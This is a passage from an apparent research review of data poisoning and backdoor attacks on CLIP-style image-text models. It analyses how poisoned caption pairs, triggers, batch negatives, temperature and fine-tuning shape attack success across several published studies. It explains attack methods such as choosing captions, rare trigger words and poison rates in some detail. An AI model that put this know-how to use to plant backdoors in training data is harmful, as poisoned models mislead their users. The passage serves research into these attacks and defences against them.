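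Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman also recommend a diverse caption set, but for a slightly different reason. They say it ensures that the poison reaches the image encoder instead of the projection layers, the last step that maps each encoder's output into the shared space. They also expect the caption embeddings to drift somewhat away from those of other captions about the target class as the model fits the poisoned pairs. If so, most of the movement is in the image embeddings, but not all of it.

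This is a good argument, but Carlini and Terzis didn't test it by comparing varied captions with repeated ones. Xiang and colleagues' encoder-swapping experiment fits it, but Wang and colleagues found that the text encoder memorises more, which is a reason for some caution.

### Poisoning the text side

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) studied attacks on text-to-image search. For example, someone types a description of a sheep and the poisoned model returns pictures of aeroplanes. They trained OpenAI's released CLIP model for ten more epochs on about 160,000 image-text pairs, made from some 32,000 pictures with about five captions each. Most of the pictures came from Flickr and the rest from PASCAL, a small labelled collection. In 125 of the pairs (0.08%), a text about sheep accompanied a picture of an aeroplane.

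The simplest version paired every sheep text with the same aeroplane picture. After training, that picture was among the top five results for 92.8% of new sheep texts, compared with 3.2% for a baseline. The result doesn't show which encoder changed, even though the attack appears to target the text encoder. The poisoned pairs have the same form as in targeted poisoning, with one image and many captions from another class. If training had moved only the aeroplane picture's embedding toward the sheep embeddings, a search for sheep would still find the picture.

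A harder version does. Yang, He and colleagues paired many sheep texts with many aeroplane pictures, then tested the model on texts and pictures that it had never seen. They repeated the training with one encoder frozen, so that only the other could change. These are the averages over five runs:

| Encoders that could change | An aeroplane came first | An aeroplane in the top five | Average rank of the best-placed aeroplane |
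|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 21% | 86% | 2.4 |
| Image encoder only | 13% | 83% | 2.8 |
| Text encoder only | 25% | 75% | 3.8 |
| Neither | 0% | 0.3% | 83.6 |

Either encoder can learn the false association on its own, as Carlini and Terzis feared. An aeroplane ranked first more often when only the text encoder was changed, and in the top five more often when only the image encoder was changed. These differences are small compared with the gap between either changed model and the untouched one.

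When both encoders can change, it is harder to tell which one contributes more to the attack. Yang, He and colleagues measured how far test embeddings in a poisoned model had moved from those in a clean one, and got conflicting results. In their main comparison, the images had moved more. That was still true when they kept only one caption per image (0.047 for images and 0.044 for texts on the Flickr and PASCAL data, 0.064 and 0.047 on COCO). But when they repeated the measurement five times on Flickr and PASCAL, the texts had moved more (0.103, against 0.094 for images), a difference they called statistically significant. These distances are also averages over test examples, so they mix the effect of the poison with any other difference between the two training runs, and I wouldn't use them to settle the question.

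These results may not carry over to the Carlini–Terzis attack. Yang, He and colleagues started from a trained model, whose encoders already matched images of sheep and aeroplanes to the right captions, and used a poison rate about 800 times that of the three-pair attack. Their many aeroplane pictures also had no new feature in common, such as a trigger, so the image encoder had no obvious shortcut to learn.

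Poisoning also works in the opposite case, where the new feature is in the text. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, the attackers added a rare nonsense word to captions from random training pairs and matched these captions with pictures of boats. They used 20 pictures with five captions each in a training set of one million pairs. A search containing the nonsense word then returned a boat first 72% of the time, compared with 0.4% in a clean model. Presumably, the encoder that receives the new feature is the one that learns the rule, although this experiment didn't check the encoders separately.

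Yang, He and colleagues also show that an attacker can define a concept loosely. They repeated the sheep attack using Visual Genome, a set of pictures with short descriptions but no class labels. They searched the descriptions for "sheep", "lamb" or "goat" to find sheep, and for "plane" or "jet" to find aeroplanes. After training on this data, which mixed goats with the sheep, the model put an aeroplane in the top five for 88% of sheep texts from the Flickr and PASCAL test data, slightly more than the 86.4% from poisoning the Flickr and PASCAL data directly.

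When Yang, He and colleagues tried every combination of the 20 PASCAL classes, most attacks worked well, but it was harder to make a text retrieve pictures of people. People also appear in many pictures filed under other classes, such as a family at a dining table, and the captions often mention the people and ignore the table. Yang, He and colleagues suggest that the poisoned pairs were therefore a smaller share of the training examples involving people. The loose link between captions and concepts makes poisoning possible, but it also adds clean examples that compete with the poisoned ones.

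### Some captions work better than others

*ToxicTextCLIP* tested whether the choice of caption matters once every caption mentions the target. It starts from the premise that a caption about a class usually also describes a background, which may have little to do with the class. For example, "people watch the zebras from the deck of the tent" contains the right word, but its embedding also has to represent people, a deck and a tent. The caption's similarity to the average embedding of the zebra prompts was 72.36, where 100 would be a perfect match. A generated caption that put the zebra on grassland scored 80.23. For refrigerators, a caption about a girl leaning on an open one scored 75.30, and a description of one in a kitchen between dish cabinets scored 87.72.

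The method has two parts, a selector and an augmenter. The selector takes existing captions about the target class and separates the class from the background by deleting a few words at a time and looking for the remaining text that still matches the caption's image but is far from the class. It then ranks the captions by how close that background is to the class, so a zebra on grassland ranks above a zebra seen from a tent. The augmenter, a small text generator, writes more captions based on the best ones. Both parts use a public CLIP model, so the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's model.

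The experimenters chose 24 photos, assigned each a random wrong class and paired each with 35 captions about that class. They trained on one million pairs from CC3M. When they used existing captions unchanged, as in the approach of Yang, He and colleagues, 15 of the 24 photos were classified as their assigned wrong class. With the full method, 23 were. On YFCC, the number rose from 16 to 22.

The full method changes several things at once, since the generated captions are also more fluent and more varied than the originals. A version without the augmenter is more informative because it uses only real captions and changes only which ones the attacker picks. It succeeded on 20 of 24 photos. A version with the augmenter but without the selector succeeded on 21. (The paper's text swaps these two figures from its table, but they differ by only one photo.) Choosing captions with a fitting background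 seems to help, although a difference of five photos out of 24 isn't conclusive.

Suitable captions can be hard to find. In a collection of one million captions, more than half of the 1,000 ImageNet classes had fewer than 30 suitable ones. An attacker who needs only three captions would have less trouble, but searching works best for common concepts, so an attacker targeting a rare concept may have to write or generate the captions.

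*ToxicTextCLIP* also comes closest to testing the argument for varied captions. It used the same caption generator throughout but varied how captions were selected. Ordinary selection gave captions that repeated many of the same phrases, and the attack worked on 18 of the 24 photos. Favouring different wordings raised this to 20. Discarding near-duplicates as well raised it to 23, and the share of two-word phrases that were unique rose from 56% to 97%. Carlini and Terzis would predict this. But variety could also help by cancelling out irrelevant details, as the five-caption example suggests, and the experiment didn't measure how far each encoder moved.

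## What do the other pairs in the batch do to a poisoned pair?

At first, the other pairs help the attacker. The loss treats every other caption in the batch as wrong for the poisoned photo, even one that describes it correctly. Training therefore pushes a dog photo captioned as basketball away from captions about dogs. Once the photo has moved close to basketball captions, any other basketball captions in the batch start to push it away. Both effects follow from the formula for the loss, but nobody seems to have isolated them in image-text training. The closest experiments use image-only models and text search.

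### One pull and many pushes

Take the half of the loss that compares one image with every caption in the batch. Write $s_k$ for the image's similarity to caption $k$, and $p_k$ for the probability the model gives that caption:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(s_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

The loss for this image is $-\log p_{\text{own}}$, which we can split into two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{s_{\text{own}}}{\tau} + \log \sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)$$

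Raising the similarity to the image's own caption lowers the first term at a rate of $1/\tau$ and raises the logarithm at a rate of $p_{\text{own}}/\tau$. Raising the similarity to any other caption affects only the logarithm. This gives the slope already seen for a pair's own caption, and a new one for every other caption:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_{\text{own}}} = -\frac{1-p_{\text{own}}}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_k} = \frac{p_k}{\tau}$$

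Training moves against the slope, so it pulls the image towards its own caption with a weight of $(1-p_{\text{own}})/\tau$ and pushes it away from every other caption with a weight of $p_k/\tau$. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, derived the same slopes for models trained only on images. They point out that the weight of the pull equals the total weight of the pushes, because the probabilities add up to 1.

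If we ignore the rescaling of embeddings to length one, the combined force on the image embedding points along $t_{\text{own}} - \sum_j p_j t_j$, where $t_j$ is the embedding of caption $j$. The image embedding moves towards that of its own caption and away from the average of all the caption embeddings in the batch, weighted by $p_j$.

### A dog photo captioned as basketball

Suppose a batch has only four captions, the temperature is 0.07, and the attacker has paired a dog photo with a caption about basketball. The similarities are invented:

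| Caption | Similarity to the photo | Probability | Effect on the photo (before dividing by $\tau$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own, about basketball | 0.10 | 0.05 | pull of 0.95 |
| About a dog | 0.30 | 0.91 | push of 0.91 |
| About a teapot | 0.05 | 0.03 | push of 0.03 |
| About a bridge | 0 | 0.01 | push of 0.01 |

The low starting similarity of 0.10 is realistic. According to *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, the pairs with the lowest image-text similarity in a dataset can be confidently classed as poisoned.

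The dog caption accounts for 96% of the total push (0.91 out of 0.95), so the push is almost entirely away from dogs. Without that caption, the model would give the basketball caption a probability of 58%, and the pull would fall from 0.95 to 0.42. A correct description in the batch therefore more than doubles the pull towards the false caption.

Other dog captions also push ordinary dog photos away, but an ordinary dog photo's own caption pulls it back toward dogs. If its own caption and another dog caption both have a similarity of 0.30 to the photo, the pull is 0.51 and the push from the other caption is 0.49. The parts of the two caption embeddings that stand for "dog" nearly cancel, so the photo stays near dogs. The caption in the poisoned pair isn't about dogs, so its pull doesn't cancel the push away from them.

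Even with this strong pull, the photo's embedding moves slowly at first because no clean pairs reinforce its updates, as Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman explain.

### A realistic batch

A batch of four exaggerates the dog caption's influence. In a batch of 1,024, a thousand unrelated captions can together outweigh it, depending on the temperature. Suppose that the photo has the same similarities to its own caption and the dog caption as before, and a similarity of 0 to the other 1,022:

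| Temperature | Dog caption's share of the push | Pull with the dog caption | Pull if an unrelated caption replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 7% | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| 0.03 | 96% | 33.3 | 32.4 |
| 0.01 | practically all | 100 | 4.4 |

(The pulls here include the division by $\tau$.)

At a temperature of 0.07, where CLIP starts, the unrelated captions provide most of the push, and the dog caption makes no visible difference to the pull. At 0.03, nearly all of the push is away from the dog caption. At 0.01, the lowest temperature Radford and colleagues allowed, the photo already matches its false caption better than any of the unrelated ones, so the dog caption is almost the only thing still moving it. How much the dog caption helps the attacker depends on how far the temperature has fallen by the time the model is fitting the poison. Real similarities also vary more than in this example,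 and a few captions about wolves or puppies would add to the push from the dog caption.

The batch must also contain a caption about dogs. If a concept appears in 0.1% of captions, the chance of finding it at least once among the other 1,023 is

$$1 - 0.999^{1023} \approx 0.64$$

Over 30 epochs, a poisoned pair would meet such a caption in about 19 batches. With batches of 128, the chance of meeting one in any given batch is only 12%, while each of CLIP's batches of 32,768 would contain about 33. Larger batches should therefore make the push away from the true description more regular, especially at low temperatures.

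The loss also compares each caption with every image, which pushes the poisoned photo away from the dog caption a second time. The photo matches that caption but counts as a wrong image for it. If the photo is as similar to the caption as the caption's own picture is, it gets about half of the probability, and training lowers its similarity to the caption, so the clean pair contributes to the attack.

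This half of the loss can also work against the attacker, who wants the caption to stay where it is and the photo to move. The wrong images for the basketball caption may include a real photo of basketball. If the caption has a similarity of 0.30 to the real photo and 0.10 to the dog photo, the numbers are the same as in the table of four captions, and training pushes the caption away from real basketball.

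### When the photo gets close to the target

Suppose training has raised the photo's similarity to its own caption to 0.50. Another basketball caption in the batch, from an ordinary pair, has a similarity of 0.45, and two unrelated captions have similarities of 0.10 and 0. At a temperature of 0.07, the model gives the photo's own caption a probability of 67% and the other basketball caption 33%. The pull is now 0.33, and the other basketball caption accounts for 99% of the push.

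Researchers call a caption like this a false negative, because the loss counts it as a mismatch although it fits. The dog caption is also a false negative, judged by what the photo shows. The false negative pushes the photo away from the target concept, but that doesn't undo the attack, because the photo's own caption pulls the other way. If both captions have a similarity of 0.8 to the concept, like the good basketball caption in the previous section's example, the basketball parts of the pull and the push are equal to within 1%. The remaining force moves the photo towards whatever distinguishes its own caption from the other one, such as a boy on a bus.

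The attacker does worse if the photo's own caption is poor. With the rural basketball hoop caption, whose similarity to basketball was 0.3, the net force points away from basketball. Poor captions therefore hurt the attacker more late in training, when the competing captions are good basketball captions, than at the start, when they are mostly about dogs.

These false negatives probably stop the photo from getting much closer to the target, but the attacker only needs the photo to be closer to basketball than to dogs. At this stage, the basketball captions hardly push it back towards dogs.

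A lower temperature makes the loss less tolerant of false negatives, as *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) describes it. Wang and Liu found that a small temperature concentrates the push on an image's nearest neighbours, which are often pictures of the same thing. At 0.01, the example above gives the photo's own caption a probability of 99.3%, so both the pull and the push nearly vanish. But if the other basketball caption also had a similarity of 0.50, the push would be about 50 after dividing by the temperature, compared with 7 at a temperature of 0.07. A low temperature therefore sharpens the push between basketball captions as well as the push away from the true description.

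### What the batch teaches over a whole training run

So far, the calculations have covered one step at a time. For a simpler relative of CLIP's loss, there is also a result about where training ends up. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2023), in *On the Generalization of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, keep CLIP's reward for matched pairs but replace its push with the average squared similarity between a randomly drawn image and a randomly drawn caption. They prove that minimising this loss is the same as approximating a huge table of how often each image occurs with each caption. Their result can be rearranged as

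$$\mathcal{L} = \text{const} + \sum_{x,c} P(x)P(c)\left(\frac{P(x,c)}{P(x)P(c)} - f(x)\cdot g(c)\right)^2$$

where $P(x,c)$ is the probability that image $x$ and caption $c$ occur as a pair, $P(x)$ and $P(c)$ are the probabilities of each on its own, and $f(x)\cdot g(c)$ is the similarity of their embeddings. The fraction compares how often the two occur together with how often they would meet by chance. The mismatched pairs supply the "by chance" part. Without them, the loss would reward any similarity without limit.

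Zhang and colleagues' formula suggests why clean data dilutes poisoning so little, though they didn't study poisoning. Suppose a photo appears in three of three million pairs, always with a caption about basketball, and 0.1% of all captions mention basketball. The photo then occurs with basketball captions 1,000 times as often as chance would predict. If the dataset grows to 300 million pairs with the same share of basketball captions, the ratio is still 1,000. This fits Bansal and colleagues' description of a backdoor as a spurious co-occurrence of the trigger and the target.

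$P(x)$ does shrink, from one in a million to one in a hundred million, and it determines how much the model gains by getting this photo's row of the table right. A model with limited capacity might therefore not fit the row, though one with unlimited capacity still would. That agrees with the earlier findings that very small networks never learned the backdoor and that the signal from 75 poisoned pairs weakened above a million clean pairs.

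The paper also bounds the error of a linear probe. One term in the bound is the share of pairs in which the image and its caption belong to different classes. Adding three false pairs to three million raises that share by about one in a million, which is consistent with the observation that poisoned models do as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. The bound is an average over all images, so it can't be used to predict what happens to the one photo the attacker targets.

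The theorem doesn't cover CLIP's own loss, and it assumes embeddings can have any length. CLIP's similarities can't exceed 1, so the ratio of 1,000 shows only the direction of the loss's effect.

### Batch size and temperature in experiments

Carlini and Terzis did not vary the batch size, the temperature or the negatives. Bansal and colleagues used small batches and Huang and colleagues used larger ones, and both got near-perfect backdoors, so a backdoor doesn't need a large batch. Comparing the two studies doesn't reveal much more, because they also differ in other ways.

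Direct tests exist for models trained only on images. SimCLR, one such method, takes two randomly cropped and recoloured copies of each picture, pulls them together and pushes them away from the copies of the other pictures in the batch. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, attacked it on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They added a faint trigger to 500 pictures of trucks, 1% of the training data, so that the model would take any picture with the trigger for a truck. They then varied the settings of the victim's training:

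| Batch size | Attack success | | Temperature | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 90.88% | | 0.1 | 10.18% |
| 512 | 91.27% | | 0.2 | 12.22% |
| 1,024 | 89.39% | | 0.5 | 26.81% |
| | | | 0.8 | 81.92% |

Batch size made almost no difference within this range. By contrast, *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) reports that attack success against code-summarising models at a 0.1% poison rate fell from over 80% with a batch size of 1 to under 5% with a batch size of 32.

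Temperature appears to matter a great deal. At a temperature of 0.1, the attack success rate was 10%, which is chance with ten classes, so the backdoor had no effect. This would make sense if false negatives were the attacker's main problem. The attack needs pictures with the trigger to stay close to pictures of other trucks, and a low temperature pushes the truck pictures apart.

However, there are good reasons to doubt the temperature figures. Elsewhere in the paper, Sun and colleagues report a 91.27% attack success rate for SimCLR at a temperature of 0.2, with the same dataset, network and poison rate, but the temperature table gives 12.22% at 0.2. They also attacked MoCo, which uses the same kind of loss, at a temperature of 0.1, and report 96.84%. Another problem is that the MoCo table lists a 90.88% attack success rate for a model with no backdoor. These figures can't all describe the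 same conditions, so the temperature result needs repeating before anyone builds on it.

Even a correct result for SimCLR might not apply to CLIP. The truck pictures are real trucks, and SimCLR pairs each with a copy of itself, so nothing in the batch pushes a picture away from its true description, as the dog caption does in CLIP. SimCLR therefore shows only the effect that works against the attacker. In CLIP, a lower temperature strengthens both effects, and the calculations above don't show which would outweigh the other.

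Sun and colleagues also attacked BYOL and SimSiam, two methods whose losses have no negative pairs. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 94.78% of the time on BYOL and 84.63% on SimSiam. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it succeeded slightly more often on both (99.82% and 98.58%) than on SimCLR (96.45%). An image-only model can therefore learn a backdoor without negatives. Sun and colleagues argue that whatever spreads different pictures apart, which in SimCLR is the negatives, weakens the link between the trigger and the target class. As evidence, they show that pictures with their trigger stayed more bunched together during training than those with triggers from two less successful attacks, though the bunching may be a result of the attack's success as much as a cause of it.

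Negatives may still matter for choosing which images to poison. In *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (2024), a selection rule with an attracting and a repelling term gave 74.46% success against SimCLR on 100 ImageNet classes, while the attracting term alone gave 1.79%. But this experiment changed only the attacker's choice of images, not the victim's loss.

### Negatives chosen to be difficult

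The most direct test of negatives under poisoning comes from text search. In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied systems that use a contrastive loss to match questions with the passages that answer them, much as CLIP matches images with captions. They introduced grammatical errors into 20% of the training questions and the passages that answer them, so that the model learned to match errors with errors. They then added 10,000 passages with errors to a collection of 21 million, and counted the attack as successful if a question with errors brought up at least one of these passages in the top 50 results.

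Besides the other passages in the batch, developers of search systems often use hard negatives, which are passages on the right topic that don't contain the answer. Long and colleagues compared different mixtures, and in some runs they removed the poisoned passages from the in-batch negatives:

| Negatives for each question | Poisoned passages among the in-batch negatives | Success, questions with errors | Success, questions without errors |
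|---|---|---|---|
| 127 in-batch | kept | 14.71% | 1.67% |
| 127 in-batch | removed | 25.69% | 7.04% |
| 63 in-batch, 64 hard | kept | 32.92% | 3.94% |
| 63 in-batch, 64 hard | removed | 72.69% | 21.95% |
| 128 hard | no in-batch negatives | 82.73% | 40.85% |

Removing the poisoned passages more than doubled the success rate in the mixed setting. Long and colleagues explain that poisoned examples in the same batch push each other apart. A question with errors has to match its own passage but not the other passages with errors, so the model learns that errors alone aren't enough for a match. The same false-negative effect pushes the dog photo away from other basketball captions.

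Other poisoned pairs in the batch weaken CLIP attacks less because these attacks use so little poison. With 20% of the data poisoned, about 25 of the other 127 passages in a batch contain errors. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a poisoned pair in a batch of 1,024 is usually the only one. The same rate would put about three poisoned pairs in each batch of 32,768, so an attack on a model trained with batches as large as OpenAI's might lose some strength.

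Long and colleagues attribute the danger of hard negatives to the fact that they are mostly free of poison, but their table suggests a further reason. In the two settings with the poisoned passages removed, all the negatives were clean, yet the attack worked 72.69% of the time when half of the negatives were hard and 25.69% when none were. A plausible explanation is that the model can rule out an ordinary negative by its topic, but a hard negative is about the right topic, so the grammatical errors become a useful clue to which passage is correct. Something similar may happen in a CLIP backdoor when a dog photo with a trigger has a basketball caption and the batch also contains a dog caption. The dog in the photo matches the wrong caption, so the model has only the trigger to identify the right one.

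The same kind of test would work for CLIP. Someone could train on the usual poisoned data but remove correct descriptions of each poisoned photo from that photo's negatives. If the argument about true descriptions is right, the attack should then need more poisoned pairs.

### A loss that scores each pair separately

Another way to test the role of the batch is to use a loss in which the captions don't compete for a share of probability. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced the softmax in CLIP's loss with a separate yes-or-no question for each image and caption in the batch, namely whether the two belong together. They call the resulting models SigLIP. The model's probability that an image and a caption with similarity $s$ are a pair is

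$$\sigma(ts+b) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(ts+b))}$$

where $t$ plays the role of $1/\tau$ and $b$ is a learned offset. Training starts with $t=10$ and $b=-10$, so the model initially expects almost every combination to be a mismatch. (The formula printed in the paper gives $b$ the opposite sign from the pseudocode. The pseudocode fits the starting value of −10.)

The pull towards an image's own caption is now $t(1-\sigma(ts_{\text{own}}+b))$, and the push from another caption is $t\,\sigma(ts_k+b)$, so each depends on only one caption's similarity to the image. With the starting values and the dog photo's similarities, the pull towards the basketball caption is about 10 whether or not the batch contains a dog caption, and the push from the dog caption is only 0.009.

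The push can become strong later, because training also changes $t$ and $b$. With invented values of $t=100$ and $b=-25$, the model classifies a pair as a match when its similarity is above 0.25. The dog caption's similarity to the photo is 0.30, so it pushes with a weight of 99. In SigLIP, the dog caption has no effect on the pull, but the loss can still push the photo away from its true description.

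False negatives could hold the photo back more in SigLIP than in CLIP. With the same invented values, a photo with a similarity of 0.50 to its own caption gets almost no further pull from it, while another basketball caption at 0.45 pushes the photo away with the full weight of 100. The photo would then move back until the pull and push balanced, which might still leave it closer to basketball than to dogs. The formula alone doesn't show whether SigLIP would be easier or harder to poison.

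SigLIP's results on clean data support the view that a few similar captions matter more than the many unrelated ones. Because each image-caption combination has its own term in the loss, Zhai and colleagues could drop chosen negatives without changing anything else. A batch of about 16,000 pairs has some 268 million mismatches. Keeping only the hardest mismatches, those with the highest loss, nearly preserved the model's quality, while keeping only the easiest didn't work at all.

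SigLIP models kept their lead over softmax models as more of the training data was corrupted, whether by replacing images or captions with random noise or by shuffling captions between pairs. This doesn't show that SigLIP resists poisoning, because random mismatches attach each image to a different wrong idea, while an attacker attaches one photo or trigger to the same wrong idea every time. A high score on ordinary tests doesn't show that an attack has failed either. The main poisoning studies all used the softmax loss, so whether the same few pairs would be enough to poison SigLIP is still an open question.

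## Why does zero-shot classification turn the planted association into a wrong answer?

Zero-shot classification picks the class whose prompts lie closest to the picture, so a planted association produces a wrong answer when it makes the target class's prompts the closest. The prompts pass through the same text encoder as the attacker's captions, and the user never trains on clean labelled pictures that might correct the error. Both conditions make the attack easier, but the attack doesn't depend on prompts. In several experiments, a backdoor also fooled classifiers trained on clean labelled pictures.

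### From class names to an answer

The user starts with a list of class names. A bare name such as "crane" makes a poor prompt because it could mean a bird or a machine, and because web captions are seldom a single word. Radford and colleagues therefore put each name into a template, "A photo of a {label}.", which raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points. Using 80 templates instead of one, such as "A photo of a big {label}." and "A photo of a small {label}.", added another 3.5 points.

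With 1,000 classes and 80 templates, the text encoder has 80,000 prompts to embed. The program then averages the 80 embeddings for each class and rescales the average to length one:

$$w_c = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{80} g(p_{i,c})}{\left\lVert\sum_{i=1}^{80} g(p_{i,c})\right\rVert}, \qquad \text{answer}(x) = \arg\max_c \; f(x)\cdot w_c$$

Here $p_{i,c}$ is the $i$-th template with the name of class $c$ filled in, $g$ is the text encoder and $f$ is the image encoder. The temperature does not affect the answer, because dividing every score by the same positive number does not change their order.

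Radford and colleagues point out that the text encoder in effect generates the weights of a linear classifier, the $w_c$ in the formula. An ordinary classifier learns those weights from labelled pictures, while CLIP computes them from words alone. Carlini and Terzis say that an attacker can only try to control an image's embedding and hope that the later classifier gets it wrong. This is likely to work with zero-shot classification, because the weights for "basketball" will lie close to the embeddings of captions about basketball. The templates bring them closer still, even when the attacker hasn't copied the prompts, because Radford and colleagues chose templates that resemble the text CLIP trains on.

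Matching a single prompt isn't enough to change the answer, because the classifier averages over all the prompts for a class. Suppose a dog photo has a similarity of 0.20 to each of the 80 basketball prompts, and training raises its similarity to one of them to 0.50. The average rises only to 0.204. Training has to move the photo's embedding towards what the 80 prompts have in common, which is the basketball.

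### How far the photo has to move

Suppose there are only three classes, and the dog photo starts with these similarities (all of the numbers are invented):

| Class | Before poisoning | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Wolf | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Basketball | 0.12 | 0.21 |

The "after" column comes from moving the photo's embedding away from the dog prompt and towards the basketball prompt by equal amounts. The calculation assumes that the class embeddings are fairly similar, since they all describe photos of something (0.85 between dog and wolf, and 0.7 between basketball and each animal). The photo's new embedding still has a cosine similarity of 0.97 to its old one, but this small movement is enough to change the answer to basketball, with a similarity of only 0.21.

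The attacker needs the target class to outscore every class on the list, not only the true one. When the basketball and dog prompts tie at 0.199, the wolf prompt scores 0.206, so the model would call the photo a wolf. A long list makes it harder for the target to win, particularly if it includes many classes similar to the true one.

Real backdoors move images much further than this. In Bansal and colleagues' poisoned model, photos with a noise trigger had a similarity of only 0.19 to their clean copies. That leaves the attacker a wide margin, which may be why slightly different prompts don't undo the attack.

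### A classifier that learns from pictures

A linear probe uses the same image embeddings but learns its weights from clean labelled images the attacker has never seen. If the shared text encoder were the only reason the attack works, a probe should resist it.

Carlini and Terzis found that in targeted poisoning, a linear probe misclassified the attacker's chosen photo if and only if the zero-shot classifier did. With backdoors, however, the zero-shot classifier could be vulnerable when the probe was not. They did not explain this difference and suggested it as a topic for future work.

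One possible explanation is that an image can match a caption without resembling the images that normally go with it. Even a well-matched image and caption have a similarity of only about 0.3, so much of the caption's embedding lies in directions that ordinary images hardly use. Training can therefore move a triggered photo's embedding closer to banana captions along one of those directions instead of towards photos of real bananas.

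Suppose real banana pictures use one direction in the embedding space and only triggered pictures use another. The banana prompt has a component of 0.6 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second. A real banana picture with a component of 0.5 in the first direction scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. A triggered dog photo with a component of 0.6 in the second gets the same score, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If a probe starts with all its weights at zero and trains on clean pictures, its weight on the second direction stays at zero because none of those pictures uses it. The probe would give the triggered photo a banana score of zero.

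Some evidence supports this. Bansal and colleagues found that their poisoned model placed real banana pictures among the other clean pictures, far from the triggered ones. The distance they report between the banana and triggered pictures corresponds to a similarity of 0.25, only slightly higher than the 0.19 between a triggered photo and its clean copy.

Bansal and colleagues took the image encoder from a model whose training data included 1,500 poisoned pairs and trained a linear probe on it with clean ImageNet pictures. The patch backdoor still worked 89.81% of the time, compared with 99.94% for zero-shot classification with text prompts. The embeddings of triggered pictures must therefore share something with those of real bananas that a probe can pick up, even though the two groups lie far apart. The probe, like zero-shot classification, chooses the class with the highest score, so a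 triggered picture only has to score higher for "banana" than for any other class.

The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Carlini and Terzis's backdoor was much weaker, succeeding about 50% of the time with 300 pairs, so a slightly less favourable classifier could have defeated it. Bansal and colleagues' backdoor was stronger, but its success rate also fell by about ten percentage points under the probe. In both studies, then, the backdoor worked somewhat better against prompts than against a probe.

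The explanation doesn't obviously cover targeted poisoning, where the probe and the prompts both failed. A single dog photo has no new feature such as a trigger, so perhaps the model can fit it only by using features it already has for other pictures. That would place the photo among real pictures of basketball. Neither study measured this.

### Retraining the image encoder

A probe leaves the encoder as it is. Bansal and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which the image encoder itself trains further on labelled pictures. They used 50,000 clean ImageNet pictures, 50 for each class, and trained for ten epochs. This removed the backdoor almost completely:

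| How the user classifies pictures | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Attack success, patch trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, no further training | 19.06% | 99.94% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged encoder | about 40% | 89.81% |
| Encoder fine-tuned on 5,000 labelled pictures | 12.43% | 0% |
| Encoder fine-tuned on 10,000 | 21.88% | 0% |
| Encoder fine-tuned on 50,000 | 40.86% | 0% |

The probe and the encoder that trained on 50,000 pictures are about equally accurate, but the trigger works on the probe nine times out of ten and never on the encoder. Training on clean labels therefore doesn't remove the backdoor unless it also changes the encoder.

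Fine-tuning worked almost as well against the other triggers. The most successful attack afterward, which puts a patch on pictures with truthful banana captions, succeeded 0.17% of the time. The number of poisoned pairs made little difference, with a success rate of 0.15% for 75 pairs and 0.13% for 300. Fine-tuning also raised the similarity between a photo and its triggered copy from 0.19 to about 0.65, not far below the 0.8 in a model without a backdoor.

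Bansal and colleagues suggest that the encoder forgets much of what it learned in its original training (catastrophic forgetting). The result with 5,000 pictures supports this, since the model became less accurate than with prompts alone. The learning rate may also have helped weaken the backdoor. It was ten times higher than in their fine-tuning with the contrastive loss, which barely weakened the backdoor. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the labels and how much from larger changes to the weights.

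Users who never retrain the encoder don't get this protection. According to *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026), systems built on CLIP, including image search, models that answer questions about pictures, and safety-critical applications, typically keep it frozen.

### Five backdoors and several uses

In June 2026, Xiang and colleagues tested whether five CLIP backdoors still worked when someone used the same model for a different purpose. Three of them teach the model to respond to an image trigger. These are the Carlini–Terzis attack; *BadEncoder* (2021), in which the attacker changes the image encoder's weights directly so that triggered pictures get embeddings like those of the target class; and Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP, which optimises the trigger to match the text of the target class.

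Bai and colleagues' attack, also named BadCLIP, combines an image trigger with a specially trained prompt. The fifth is *ToxicTextCLIP*, which poisons captions.

Xiang and colleagues planted every backdoor by fine-tuning OpenAI's released model rather than by poisoning pretraining. They tested mainly on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, where random guessing is right about 10% of the time.

| Attack | Classification with prompts | Classifier trained on image embeddings | Image-text retrieval |
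|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0001 |
| *BadEncoder* | 0.9998 | 0.9996 | 0.0001 |
| BadCLIP (Liang) | 0.9994 | 0.9992 | 0.0001 |
| BadCLIP (Bai) | 0.0973 | 1.0000 | 0.0010 |
| *ToxicTextCLIP* | 0.0971 | not applicable | 0.0009 |

The first two columns show attack success rates. The three image-trigger attacks worked about equally well with and without prompts, and swapping encoders between clean and poisoned models traced all three to the image encoder. *BadEncoder* succeeded 99.98% of the time with the poisoned image encoder and a clean text encoder, and 9.88% of the time with a clean image encoder and the poisoned text encoder. The figures for Liang and colleagues' attack were 99.93% and 9.94%, similar to those given earlier for the Carlini–Terzis attack.

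Swapping encoders between the clean and poisoned models makes sense because both started from the same weights, so one model's text encoder still works with the other's image encoder. Two models trained separately from scratch would have unrelated embedding spaces, so mixing their encoders would give meaningless results.

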